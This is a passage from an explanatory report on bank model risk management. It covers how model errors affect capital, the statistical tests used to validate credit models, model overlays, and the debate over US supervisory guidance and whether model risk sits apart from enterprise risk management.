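| Correlation set by the rules | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| Loss in the extreme year | $76.1 million | $84.8 million |
| Expected loss | $8.0 million | $10.4 million |
| Capital needed | $68.1 million | $74.4 million |

The bank is therefore $6.3 million short of capital, and it has also underestimated its expected losses by $2.4 million. Expected losses rise by 30%, but required capital rises by only 9% because the formula already allows for a disastrous year.

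This error could have come from a programming mistake or from using a sound model on a riskier group of borrowers, and the dollar figures would be the same either way.

### Two models with one faulty data source

Aggregate model risk is the combined risk from many models. The agencies attribute it to models that depend on one another, to shared data, assumptions or methods, and to anything else that could disrupt several models at once.

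Suppose the bank also has an early-warning model, which reviews existing borrowers every month and flags those whose credit the bank should cut. Both models get companies' sales figures from the same outside supplier. The supplier then mistakenly counts some sales twice. The loan model approves companies that are weaker than they look, and the early-warning model fails to flag them.

Suppose each model has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and each failure costs $10 million. The expected annual cost is $500,000 per model, or $1 million in total. If the failures are independent, both models fail in the same year with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is about once in 400 years. If every failure comes from the shared data, both fail together about once in 20 years, so a $20 million loss is 20 times as likely. The expected cost is still $1 million, so adding up the individual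 assessments gives the same total in both cases.

Even $20 million may be too low, because the early-warning model was supposed to limit the damage from bad approvals. The cost of one model's failure depends on whether the other is working, and rating each model separately leaves that out.

If a bank's model inventory lists the sources of each model's inputs, the bank can look up every model that relies on a given supplier. The British authority wants inventories to help identify such dependencies, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Shared assumptions are harder to find, since two teams may both assume steady house prices without writing it down. Even when the model risk team finds a shared supplier or assumption, the board may not hear of it.

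### Putting a number on model risk

Ratings put models in order but do not tell a bank how much money it could lose. Di Francesco and colleagues propose a direct measure, the expected impact of using a model:

R = Σₛ Σₒ P(s) × P(o | s) × I(s, o)

For each situation s and output o, the formula multiplies the chance of the situation, the chance that the model gives that output in it, and the resulting cost. Benefits count as negative costs. The paper applies the formula to software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It compares human inspection with full automation and with a hybrid in which an inspector checks the software's most serious findings. If all defects were cracks, the hybrid would be best when more than 87.2% of welds were sound.

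The method works there because the researchers could count the software's mistakes on 246 test images and put a price on each kind. A bank could do something similar for a fraud model, which makes many small decisions whose outcomes are soon known. Doing this is much harder for a model that prices a ten-year contract or predicts losses in a rare crisis, because the bank has few outcomes to count.

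Cont avoids assigning probabilities to models. He gathers a set of models that all reproduce the market prices of widely traded options, and uses each to price a contract that has no market price. The measure of model risk is the gap between the highest and lowest answers:

μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X]

X is the contract's payoff, and E_Q[X] is its price under model Q, with the maximum and minimum taken over the whole set of models. In one of Cont's examples, one model allows sudden jumps in an asset's price and another allows only smooth moves. Both models give a price of 3.54 for an ordinary option. For an option that becomes worthless if the asset's price reaches a set barrier, the prices are 1.63 and 2.73, a gap of 1.10, or 40% of the higher price. A model that matches market prices can therefore still misprice a less common contract.

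A bank could apply the same idea to its loan book. Suppose three reasonable models predict default rates of 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.2%, and therefore losses of $7.6 million, $8.0 million and $8.8 million. The gap between the lowest and highest losses is $1.2 million. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) refines this with two measures that depend on where the bank's chosen model lies in the range. The absolute measure is the percentage by which the worst case exceeds the bank's estimate, which is 10% if the bank uses the middle model. The relative measure divides the distance from the estimate to the worst case by the whole range, giving 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. A relative measure near 100% means the bank has chosen one of the most optimistic models.

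The main objection is that the set may not contain the right model. In this example, the true loss of $10.4 million lies well outside the range, so the small gap would have been falsely reassuring. Cont accepts that a bank cannot assume the set contains the true model, and that the measure's relevance depends partly on which models the bank includes. He thinks the choice is easier for options because the market has settled on a group of standard models. But models can agree because they share an error. Before the 2008 crisis, a comparison of banks' mortgage models might have shown a narrow range for that reason.

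A bank could add more extreme models, but the range may become too wide to use. *Handling model risk with XVAs* (2022), a paper on derivatives pricing, argues that worst-case methods are typically so conservative that a bank relying on them could not offer competitive prices. *A Novel Approach to Quantification of Model Risk for Practitioners* (2017) acknowledges that measuring model risk requires another model, which may itself be wrong.

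Another approach is to hold extra capital for uncertainty about a model's inputs. Baviera calculates this add-on as:

add-on = [(RC − RC₀) + (EL − EL₀)] / RC₀

RC₀ and EL₀ are the capital and expected loss if the bank treats its default and loss rates as certain. RC and EL are the same quantities when the bank allows for uncertainty in those rates. He estimated that uncertainty from Moody's records of corporate defaults between 1983 and 2019 and ran ten million simulations.

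| What is uncertain | Add-on, all rated companies | Add-on, companies with weak ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on default only | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| Default rate only | 12.2% | 28.9% |
| Both, moving independently | 18.7% | 39.5% |
| Both, moving together as in the data | 38.5% | 66.0% |

The last two rows illustrate the same point as the shared data source. In a recession, more companies default and lenders recover less from each one, so treating the two uncertainties as separate badly understates the extra capital needed.

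The size of the add-ons is less convincing. Baviera uses the year-to-year variation in default rates to measure how uncertain a bank should be about the long-run average. Much of that variation comes from the ordinary business cycle, which the capital formula already covers by assuming an extreme year, so he probably counts some of the same risk twice. His method also assumes the formula is correct and varies only its inputs, so it faces the same objection as Cont's.

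These numbers are more useful for comparing models than for setting an exact reserve. A contract deserves more scrutiny when credible models give results that differ by 40% than when their results agree, even if all the models are somewhat wrong. The 2011 guidance recommended showing decision makers a range of outputs instead of a single figure, and accepted that sometimes a bank can describe its uncertainty only in words. For the loan book, a useful report would give the range of $7.6 million to $8.8 million and state that all three models assume future borrowers will behave like past ones.

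## How a bank validates a model

The business loan model predicts that 200 of its 10,000 borrowers will default this year. If 260 default, someone at the bank has to decide, as part of validation, whether the model is wrong or the year was unlucky.

### One model from purpose to retirement

The loan model starts when the head of business lending wants quicker decisions on loans of about $100,000 to small companies. This manager writes a business case stating what the model should predict, which customers it will cover and how staff will use it, then becomes the model's owner and is responsible for it until the bank retires it. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024), a paper by people who have worked in the field, adds that the owner cannot belong to the validation or audit teams.

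Developers then gather records of past loans, choose the financial ratios the model will use, and fit it. They hold back some loans, ideally including some from a later year, to test the model on borrowers whose loans were not used to fit it. They also write down the data, assumptions and known limits in enough detail for someone new to the model to rebuild it.

Validators who had no part in this work review the model and recommend whether to approve it. An approver, often a committee of senior managers, makes the decision. In Canada, OSFI lets the approver accept a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensated for them, or if the people involved can justify using it anyway. Technology staff then install the model and check that the live system behaves as the approved version did.

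Loan officers use the model's predictions, the owner monitors their accuracy, and the validators review the model periodically. If the developers make a material change, such as adding data from customers' bank accounts, the validators review the model again. The 2011 guidance recommended comparing the old and new versions' predictions with the same actual outcomes, and reconsidering the change if the new version did no better.

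Eventually the model keeps missing its targets, or loan officers overrule it so often that it serves little purpose. OSFI wants the bank to warn everyone who relies on a model before retiring it, keep the old version for a while as a benchmark or fallback, and watch for downstream effects. For instance, the early-warning model might have been using the loan model's output.

### Conceptual soundness

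Validation has three parts. In the first, which can begin before the model makes any live predictions, the validator examines the model's design, including its theory, choice of variables, assumptions and data.

Suppose the loan model treats a high ratio of debt to profit as a sign of danger. The ratio works for profitable companies, but a loss-making company has a negative ratio, which the model could treat as very low debt. A validator who tries extreme inputs will find this error quickly. Average accuracy might not reveal it, because few companies in the data made losses.

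The data can also mislead because a bank only has repayment records for the applicants it accepted. If its loan officers used to reject most restaurants, the few they accepted may be unusually sound, and the model will then underestimate the risk of lending to restaurants in general.

The validator also changes the inputs slightly, first one at a time and then several together. If a 1% rise in a company's debt moves its probability of default from 2% to 2.02%, the validator has no cause for concern, but a jump to 4% suggests the model is unstable.

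A bank can also compare the model with a different one, such as a credit bureau's score. US regulators warned in 2011, in guidance the FDIC later adopted, that a close match can give false comfort because both models may share an error. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that, for some models, such comparisons or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them.

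### Ranking and calibration

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares a model's predictions with what happened. A credit model has to rank borrowers correctly by risk and estimate their probabilities of default accurately, and it can do either one without the other.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off score, what share of the defaulters the bank would catch and what share of the good borrowers it would wrongly flag. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use:

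AUC = P(S_D < S_N)

S_D is the score of a randomly chosen defaulter and S_N that of a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with higher scores meaning safer borrowers. Suppose two defaulters scored 420 and 560, and three companies that repaid scored 500, 610 and 700. There are six possible pairs, and the company that repaid has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Many banks report the Gini coefficient instead, also known as the accuracy ratio:

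Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Here it is 0.67. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0, while a perfect ranking gives 1 on both. In an example Tasche calls lifelike, the AUC is only 0.668.

A validator also checks whether the ranking has worsened. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sets out a test in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). The test divides the fall in AUC since development by the standard deviation of the current AUC. If the loan model's AUC has fallen from 0.78 to 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02, a typical value for 200 defaults, the result is 1.5. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about 7% of the time, so many validators would not yet call it a deterioration.

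The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model understated every borrower's risk by half, the AUC would be the same, and the bank would charge far too little interest. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, therefore needs its own tests.

An accurate total is not enough. In the invented year below, exactly 200 borrowers default, as the model predicted.

| Grade | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
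|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 | 60 |
| Weak | 2,000 | 6.0% | 120 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.0% | 200 | 200 |

The ranking also holds, since borrowers with weaker grades still defaulted more often. But the strongest borrowers defaulted twice as often as predicted, so the bank is undercharging them and overcharging the weakest.

Testing each grade separately creates a problem of its own. With 20 grades and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the grades are independent. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic tests them all at once:

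H = Σ (nᵢqᵢ − dᵢ)² / [nᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]

For each grade i, n is the number of loans, q the predicted default rate and d the number of defaults. The table gives H = 23.6. If the predictions were right and the loans defaulted independently, H would exceed 16.3 in only one year in a thousand.

### Are 260 defaults bad luck?

Independence also decides what to make of the 260 defaults. If each of n loans defaults with probability p, regardless of the others, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is:

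√[np(1 − p)] = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The 60 extra defaults are 4.3 standard deviations above the forecast. The chance of 260 or more defaults is about 1 in 44,000, and a validator who considered only this result would reject the model.

But companies do not default independently, because they share an economy. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, builds this into the test with the same model that underlies the capital formula. Borrower i defaults if:

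√ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × ξᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

X is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ξᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ determines how much the economy matters. In a year with economy X, the default rate across a large portfolio is:

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × X) / √(1 − ρ)]

Tasche considered a correlation of 5% appropriate for Germany. With that correlation, the default rate reaches 2.6% when X is −0.71, a mildly weak year for the economy. About one year in four is that weak or weaker.

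The table applies his formulas to the loan book. The last row uses the correlation that the capital rules set for a 2% probability of default.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of defaults | Chance of 260 or more | Defaults needed to reject the model at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 0.002% | 224 |
| 5% | 115 | 24% | About 420 |
| 16.4% | 232 | 25% | About 650 |

A large portfolio averages out borrowers' individual luck but not the effect of the economy they share, so for this purpose a year of 10,000 loans is closer to one observation than to 10,000. Even with a million loans, the standard deviation of the default rate at 5% correlation would still be more than one percentage point.

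Tasche reports the test result as a traffic light. Green means that defaults are below the level they would reach 5% of the time if the model were correct, and red means that they have reached the level they would reach only 0.1% of the time. The result for 260 defaults is red if loans default independently and green at a correlation of 5%. A green result doesn't show that the model is correct, because 260 defaults would also be ordinary if the true default rate were 2.6%.

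Whether the validator should assume that defaults are independent depends on what the model was built to predict. If the forecast already accounted for that year's economy, it includes much of the shared movement in defaults, so independence is more reasonable and 260 defaults are a bad sign. If 2% was meant as an average over good and bad years, the validator has to allow for correlation.

The ECB's standard calibration test, the Jeffreys test, assumes that customers default independently of one another. It calculates the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the forecast, using a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½, where D is the number of defaults and N the number of customers. The loan model would clearly fail this test. A failure is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't by itself decide whether the model is wrong.

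More years of data help, though less than one might hope. Tasche's 2006 paper also describes a test that makes no assumption about correlation between borrowers within a year. It rejects the forecast q if the average default rate over T years exceeds:

q + (σ / √T) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly default rates and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. He simulated the test for a forecast of 2% and five years of data.

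| True default rate | Forecast rejected, α = 1% | Forecast rejected, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.05% | 7.96% |
| 2.5% | 19.6% | 30.1% |
| 5.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

A bank would almost certainly notice defaults at two and a half times the forecast rate. But it would usually miss a true default rate of 2.5%, even after five years, although that error would cost this loan book $2 million a year in unexpected losses.

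### Ongoing monitoring

The bank cannot wait five years, or even one, to learn that something has changed. The third part of validation, ongoing monitoring, therefore includes measures that do not depend on defaults. The most widely used is the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's applicants with the borrowers used to build the model:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

For each band j of scores, q is the share of borrowers in that band when the developers built the model and P is the share now. Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of borrowers at first, and now hold 35%, 45% and 20%. The PSI is 0.084 + 0.005 + 0.041 = 0.13. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher value means a substantial change.

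These cut-offs are crude. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that the right critical value depends on the sample size and the number of bands. With ten bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 for 100 new applicants and about 0.001 for 10,000. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two samples. The cut-offs can also miss real shifts. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a simulated shift had an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated data sets fell below that cut-off.

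*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides standard errors for the PSI, so a bank can run a statistical test instead of relying on a fixed cut-off. The test controls the rate of false alarms, but at a bank with a million applicants almost any shift will be statistically significant, so someone still has to judge whether the shift matters.

The PSI also cannot detect a change in how borrowers behave. If a recession doubles the default rate among companies whose accounts look the same as before, the PSI stays near zero. But it can detect faulty data. If a supplier starts counting some sales twice, applicants will look stronger, and the PSI may rise months before the first bad loan defaults.

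The bank can also record why loan officers overrule the model and later check who was right. The 2011 guidance treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. Monitoring also includes checking whether the data still arrive complete and whether anyone has changed the code without permission.

How often a bank revalidates a model depends on its regulator. In 2011, US regulators asked banks to review every model at least once a year, but their 2026 guidance sets no interval. The ECB (2026) expects banks to validate models that determine capital requirements every year, and to fully validate the material ones at least every three years.

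### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is meant to ensure that people act on test results. In the 2026 guidance, it depends on expertise, independence and standing. For the loan model, someone must have the expertise to see that a negative profit breaks the debt ratio. That person must be free to report the problem without harming their pay or prospects, and must have enough authority, or enough support from senior managers, to make the head of lending fix the model or stop using it.

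In 2011 the regulators said that effective validation depends on incentives, competence and influence. They wanted banks to link validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, and suggested judging influence by how often validation had led to changes in models. That is one of the few practical measures anyone has proposed, but a low number of changes could mean either good models or timid validators.

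The most noticeable difference is that the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The change is smaller than it sounds, because under the 2011 text independence was already judged by actions and outcomes, and developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work. But the 2011 text also said that validators should generally have no responsibility for the model and no stake in the outcome of the validation. Under the 2026 text, they need only enough independence to stay objective.

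Two months later the ECB took a firmer line on models used for capital. It ranks three arrangements by how robust they are:

1. Developers and validators work in separate units that report to different senior managers.
2. They work in separate units that report to the same senior manager.
3. They are separate staff within one unit.

The ECB wants large and complex banks to adopt the first arrangement and considers the third suitable only for small entities. It adds that heavy use of machine learning may call for a more robust arrangement.

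The American agencies are right that a separate department can approve everything it sees. However, an examiner can check for separation in minutes by reading an organisation chart, but has to work through the tests to judge whether a review was rigorous. Separation is also most useful when there is pressure to approve a model. If the head of lending needs the model by the end of the quarter and also decides the validator's bonus, even a very able validator may go easy on it. The agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators, but leave banks to work out what to do about them.

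### Using a model that is unproven or flawed

Validation normally comes before first use. The 2011 guidance allowed exceptions where a lack of data or other limitations made this impossible, and called for controls on them, such as a timetable for finishing the validation. The 2026 guidance gives an urgent business need as an example of a good reason for using a model before validating it. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The 2026 passage on early use sets no deadline for completing the validation.

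Suppose the government launches an emergency loan scheme for small companies, and the bank has two weeks to prepare. The bank might let the unvalidated model decide loans of up to $20,000, send larger ones to a loan officer and cap total lending at $10 million. The cap matters most because it limits the damage however wrong the model is. A bank should set its own deadline for ending a temporary exception like this, since it can easily become permanent.

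The ECB's 2019 instructions use a four-step scale for the validators' overall verdict, running from no deficiencies to severe ones. Capital requirements are based on risk-weighted assets, and an error that could change those assets by 5% to 10% is an example of a major deficiency. An error of 10% or more is severe. If the true default rate on the modelled loans is 2.6%, the capital the model requires is about 9% too low, which would count as a major deficiency.

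Repairing the model may take months. In the meantime, the bank can restrict it to the customers for whom it still works, or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment that people make to a model's output. To correct the loan model, the bank could multiply every probability of default by 1.3, which would raise the expected loss from $8 million to $10.4 million. Adding 0.6 percentage points to each probability would give the same total, but it would raise a borrower's probability from 0.5% to 1.1%, or from 6% to only 6.6%. The two overlays therefore affect provisions equally but pricing very differently. Neither improves the ranking of borrowers, so they can't fix a model that fails to separate good companies from bad ones.

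Overlays can also hide problems. The 2011 guidance accepted cautious adjustments but warned banks not to use them as an excuse for failing to improve a model. It also noted that an adjustment may be less cautious than it looks. If a bank estimates a range of default rates from ten good years, even the worst rate in that range reflects good conditions, so planning for it does not prepare the bank for a downturn. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects an independent review of whether such adjustments are adequate, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

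### Does validation reduce errors and losses?

Validation cannot prove a model right. At best, capable people look for serious faults and find none. They can test the loan model against past recessions, but not against a kind of recession that has never happened. They also cannot stop a colleague from later using the model on customers it was never meant for. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

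There is little published evidence that validation reduces losses. The regulators wrote in 2011 that effective validation helps reduce model risk, but they gave no data. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* recommends validation to universities based on its authors' experience, also without measuring the effect.

There is better evidence that independent testing finds errors. Yin and colleagues' comparison of back-testing programs, for example, found seven defects. It is hard to tell whether finding errors saves more money than the testing costs, because a loss that validation prevented does not appear in the accounts. Comparing losses from thoroughly and lightly validated models would also mislead, because banks validate their riskiest models most thoroughly, and those would probably cause more losses anyway.

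Supervisors may already have the data for a better study. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require the largest euro-area banks to report validation results for all their approved internal models. The ECB could check whether the models that validators criticised later made worse predictions, and whether the criticised models that banks repaired did better than the ones they left unchanged.

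## Does model risk management sit apart from the rest of risk management?

When a validator finds a serious fault in a model, someone outside the validation team still has to cut a lending limit, set aside more money or tell the board. Critics argue that banks often fail to do this because they handle model risk separately from their other risks.

### Where the criticism comes from

*Managing New Technology* (Toye Scott, Stiles and Debata, 2022), a working paper from Cambridge Judge Business School, examines how well MRM could control the risks of increasingly complex algorithms if an organisation placed it inside ERM. The paper reviews published research and illustrates it with cases, including airline autopilots and the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020. It includes no interviews with bankers or new data from banks.

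Their proposal treats model risk as part of operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems. Operational risk is one of the risks that enterprise risk management covers. An organisation would check each model at four stages (data, design, implementation and performance) and then assess the combined risk of all its models. At a higher level, it would build a culture in which everyone takes responsibility for risk, set clear governance rules, rehearse possible scenarios and investigate failures.

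The criticism that MRM is detached from the rest of risk management appears in only one sentence, near the end of the paper. The researchers report that critics find current MRM practice too focused on compliance, rigid, "siloed" and lacking strategic direction from the top. They cite three articles, from 2016 and 2020, and add no evidence of their own. They also acknowledge that there is little research on how MRM and ERM combine. Finlay McGee later repeated the criticism in an interview study, so it has become better known than its evidence justifies.

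It may still be true. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A bank has to look at its risks together, because one event can cause several kinds of harm.
2. MRM works model by model, through technical specialists.
3. As a result, nobody sees the legal, reputational and strategic effects of a model's failure, or people see them and do not act.

### Do a bank's risks have to be seen together?

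The 2008 crisis is a good example. *Enterprise risk management*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, describes banks where credit officers had warned about careless mortgage lending while traders were buying securities made from mortgages. Anyone who had listened to both departments could have seen the contradiction.

A dispute over the Apple Card shows how one model can cause several kinds of trouble. In 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score. Customer service staff could not explain or challenge the decision. Toye Scott and colleagues conclude that the model discriminated against women, but New York's financial regulator reported in March 2021 that its investigation had found no unlawful discrimination.

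The case is a better example for the critics because the regulator found that the model broke no lending law. The bank still faced an investigation and a great deal of bad publicity, and testing how well the model predicted defaults would not have revealed either risk. To foresee them, someone had to ask in advance what staff would tell a customer who thought a credit limit was unfair.

It is less clear that an ERM department is the right way to bring risks together. Bromiley, McShane and colleagues, in *Enterprise Risk Management*, describe academic research on ERM as still in its infancy. The accounting scholar Michael Power warned that the term covers many different practices, and that trying to manage every risk can end in managing none. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, defend the recent emphasis on ERM but acknowledge that many people consider it misguided.

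Some evidence even suggests that a central risk function can increase risk-taking. Toye Scott and colleagues describe research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that US banks that appointed chief risk officers in the years before the crisis took on more risk. Other employees seem to have worried less about risk once somebody else was responsible for it. The risk officers also favoured new derivatives, which they thought gave them precise control. These banks may already have differed from others, so the appointments may not explain all of the extra risk. Still, the first premise supports sharing information about risks much more firmly than it supports having any particular department.

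### Does MRM work model by model?

Validation mostly sits apart from the rest of risk management, since each report normally covers one model. The organisation around validation also became more separate after regulators issued guidance in 2011. Dil (2016), in *Why Model Risk Matters*, recounts that the guidance led banks to create chief model risk officers, model risk policies and model governance departments. But Dil also notes that the regulators told banks to think of model risk as they think of credit, market and operational risk. The regulators therefore wanted specialists and wanted model risk included in the overall picture of the bank's risks.

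Banks seem to have been quicker to hire model risk specialists than to involve their boards. Bennett, in *Governance and organizational requirements for effective model risk management*, cites a 2015 survey by the research firm Chartis. Only 9% of the largest institutions surveyed included model risk governance "to a great extent" in the work of the board's risk committee, and 68% did not include it at all. The guidance had made boards responsible for model risk four years earlier. The figures are more than a decade old, and banks may have improved since.

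One practical problem in judging a bank's total model risk from reports on single models is deciding what counts as a single model. Suppose a bank uses 30 small models, each to decide $20 million of loans in one region. If the bank rates them separately, each might get only light oversight. Together they are used to decide $600 million of loans, and if they share a method, a single flaw could affect them all. Toye Scott and colleagues report that whether a bank groups such models often depends on its regulator's preference.

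The other problem is that banks record losses from model errors under other headings. When the business loan model underestimates defaults, the bank records the extra $2.4 million as a credit loss. If a faulty pricing model leads a trader to overpay for a contract, the bank records a trading loss. A risk report that uses these headings could show hardly any model risk at a bank whose models fail regularly. Moving model risk under operational risk, as Toye Scott and colleagues propose, would not help unless someone traced each large loss back to the model involved.

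ERM departments depend on that tracing. According to ProSight (2026), these departments began by drawing a single map of the bank's risks for senior managers and the board. They later took charge of the process for identifying risks, the bank's risk appetite and the reports that combine its risks. If the model risk team sends them only a list of completed validations, they have no model risks to add to the map.

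### Where model risk teams report

Surveys show that most model risk teams are formally connected to the rest of risk management. The Risk Management Association, a bankers' group, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks (RMA, 2024). At 88% of institutions, model risk management reports to one of the most senior risk managers, such as the chief risk officer or the head of enterprise risk management. The survey also found that 85% kept validation in an independent control group, up from 64% in 2022.

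The rise looks like a big change in two years, but the other answers make it less impressive.

| | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 53 firms | 100 risk leaders |
| Independent control group | 64% | 85% |
| Hybrid, partly in the business and partly separate | 21% | 3% |
| Remainder | 15% | 12% |

The remainder hardly changed. Most of the increase matches the fall in hybrids, so banks that already had some separation may have completed it. Some banks might also have described the same arrangement differently the second time.

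The two surveys may not have covered the same banks either. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 21 percentage points between two random samples, but banks chose whether to respond. RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which covers the earlier survey, reports that the share of firms whose contracts required vendors to supply useful documentation and testing fell from 64% to 45% in a year. RMA suggested that sampling might be the reason.

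ProSight, the association's successor, ran another survey shortly before the US agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026. According to ProSight's *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking*, more than half of respondents thought their institution understood very or extremely well why MRM should be independent. Most institutions kept MRM independent by having it report to a control group such as risk management. The published summary gives no sample size, and the respondents were largely risk management staff rating their own institutions.

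A reporting line is weak evidence of integration. It shows who the model risk team reports to, but not whether a finding reaches the board, how long that takes or whether it changes any decisions. Better evidence would be the share of serious findings that led the bank to change a limit, a price or a plan, and how many months each one stayed open. Neither survey summary includes such data.

In ProSight's survey, only 2% of respondents thought vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the parts of their models that customers cannot inspect. Yet 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk problems in the previous three years. Banks may have had good reasons, such as the lack of a better supplier, and they can restrict a model without dropping its vendor. Even so, if model risk teams had real influence over purchasing, more banks would probably have dropped a vendor.

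### Do boards act on warnings?

*The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a Risk.net commentary from 2026, is much gloomier than the surveys. It draws on conversations with senior model risk executives, some of whom would not dare ask inside their own banks whether the board really cares about model risk. They describe boards that note warnings from model risk teams or auditors but rarely act urgently until a regulator steps in. In some banks, when a model gives an unwelcome result, managers press the model risk team until the result looks better, instead of questioning the business.

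The commentary does not name the executives or give their number. People in a control function also have an obvious reason to think their bank undervalues it. But the account is compatible with the surveys, because a team can report to the chief risk officer and still fail to persuade the board. Some of the executives even accept part of the board's view. One at a large US bank thought it inevitable that banks prioritize the functions that earn money.

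The experience also varies between banks. The executives often mentioned Barclays and JPMorgan as banks that take model risk seriously. They thought senior leaders' backgrounds mattered, and Barclays' chief executive had previously been its chief risk officer. A former head of model risk at a large US bank complained that banks that dislike being challenged tend to give the chief risk officer's job to someone from the business side, who will keep risk managers out of the way.

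This evidence changes the third premise because the commentary describes boards that had received a warning but responded badly to it. A better risk report alone would not help a board that had already decided to wait for the regulator.

### The dispute over the 2011 guidance

If boards respond mainly to regulators, regulatory guidance matters a great deal to the people who issue the warnings. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports an unusual split within the industry. In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents banks with more than $100 billion in US assets, called for the repeal of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. Senior model risk executives at US banks opposed repeal because they wanted consistent supervision and auditing of models.

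The institute complained more broadly that guidance had become binding without going through formal rulemaking. Flowers (2025), in *Testimony of Sarah Flowers*, made this case to a House subcommittee that same month on the institute's behalf, without naming the guidance on models. She argued that examiners impose "supervisory expectations" on banks through confidential directives that banks have almost no way to appeal. Many of these directives concern routine matters, such as vendor management, that pose little threat to a bank's finances. She wanted regulators to define unsafe practices by their financial importance and to issue any binding standard as a formal rule, open to public comment.

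She also illustrated the burden with a survey from the previous year, in which banks' heads of information security reported spending 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners. The survey covered cybersecurity, so it shows that such burdens can be heavy but doesn't measure the burden for models.

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, the Bank Policy Institute asked regulators to modernise "legacy model risk frameworks" and to put banks on a more equal footing with nonbank competitors. The letter is quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports the institute's warning that outdated supervision was slowing the introduction of anti-fraud tools. For example, if a bank has a better fraud detector ready in January but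 validation lasts until June, it has to rely on the old one for five more months.

The staff cost is easier to estimate. In the RMA's 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people working on internal validation, and wanted 18 more. If we assume each validator costs $250,000 a year, 115 cost about $29 million. This is a small expense for a bank of that size, though it excludes the time developers spend answering validators' questions. The delay to useful models is therefore the better argument for lighter guidance.

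The model risk managers' best argument is the behaviour that the Risk.net commentary describes. When a validator could say that examiners would object, the head of lending could not dismiss the warning as one colleague's opinion. Both sides have interests at stake, since the institute speaks for banks that would save money and the managers' budgets and standing grew with the guidance. Their arguments are partly compatible, because the guidance could have wasted effort on harmless models and still given validators the influence they needed for dangerous ones.

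The regulators largely sided with the institute. Under the 2026 guidance, supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it, and the later rule on unsafe practices uses a test of financial harm much like the one Flowers had asked for. *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* reports that banks welcomed the chance to focus on the most important models, but that one model risk executive said everybody was in "mass confusion" because nobody knew what to do.

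US regulators have also reduced their attention to reputational risk, one of the harms the critics worry about. Flowers told Congress that the OCC and the FDIC had announced in March 2025 that they would remove references to it from their supervisory materials. She argued that examiners had used the concept against lawful businesses they disliked. A bank can still lose customers over a model that embarrasses it, but US examiners are now less likely to ask whether the bank has considered that risk.

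The pressure on banks to run ERM well could also weaken. FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Call for Rescission of OCC Heightened Risk Governance Standards* reports that the institute and another trade group asked the OCC to rescind its risk governance standards for all banks. If the OCC agreed, banks would have to maintain both MRM and the wider framework with less outside support.

### The London Whale

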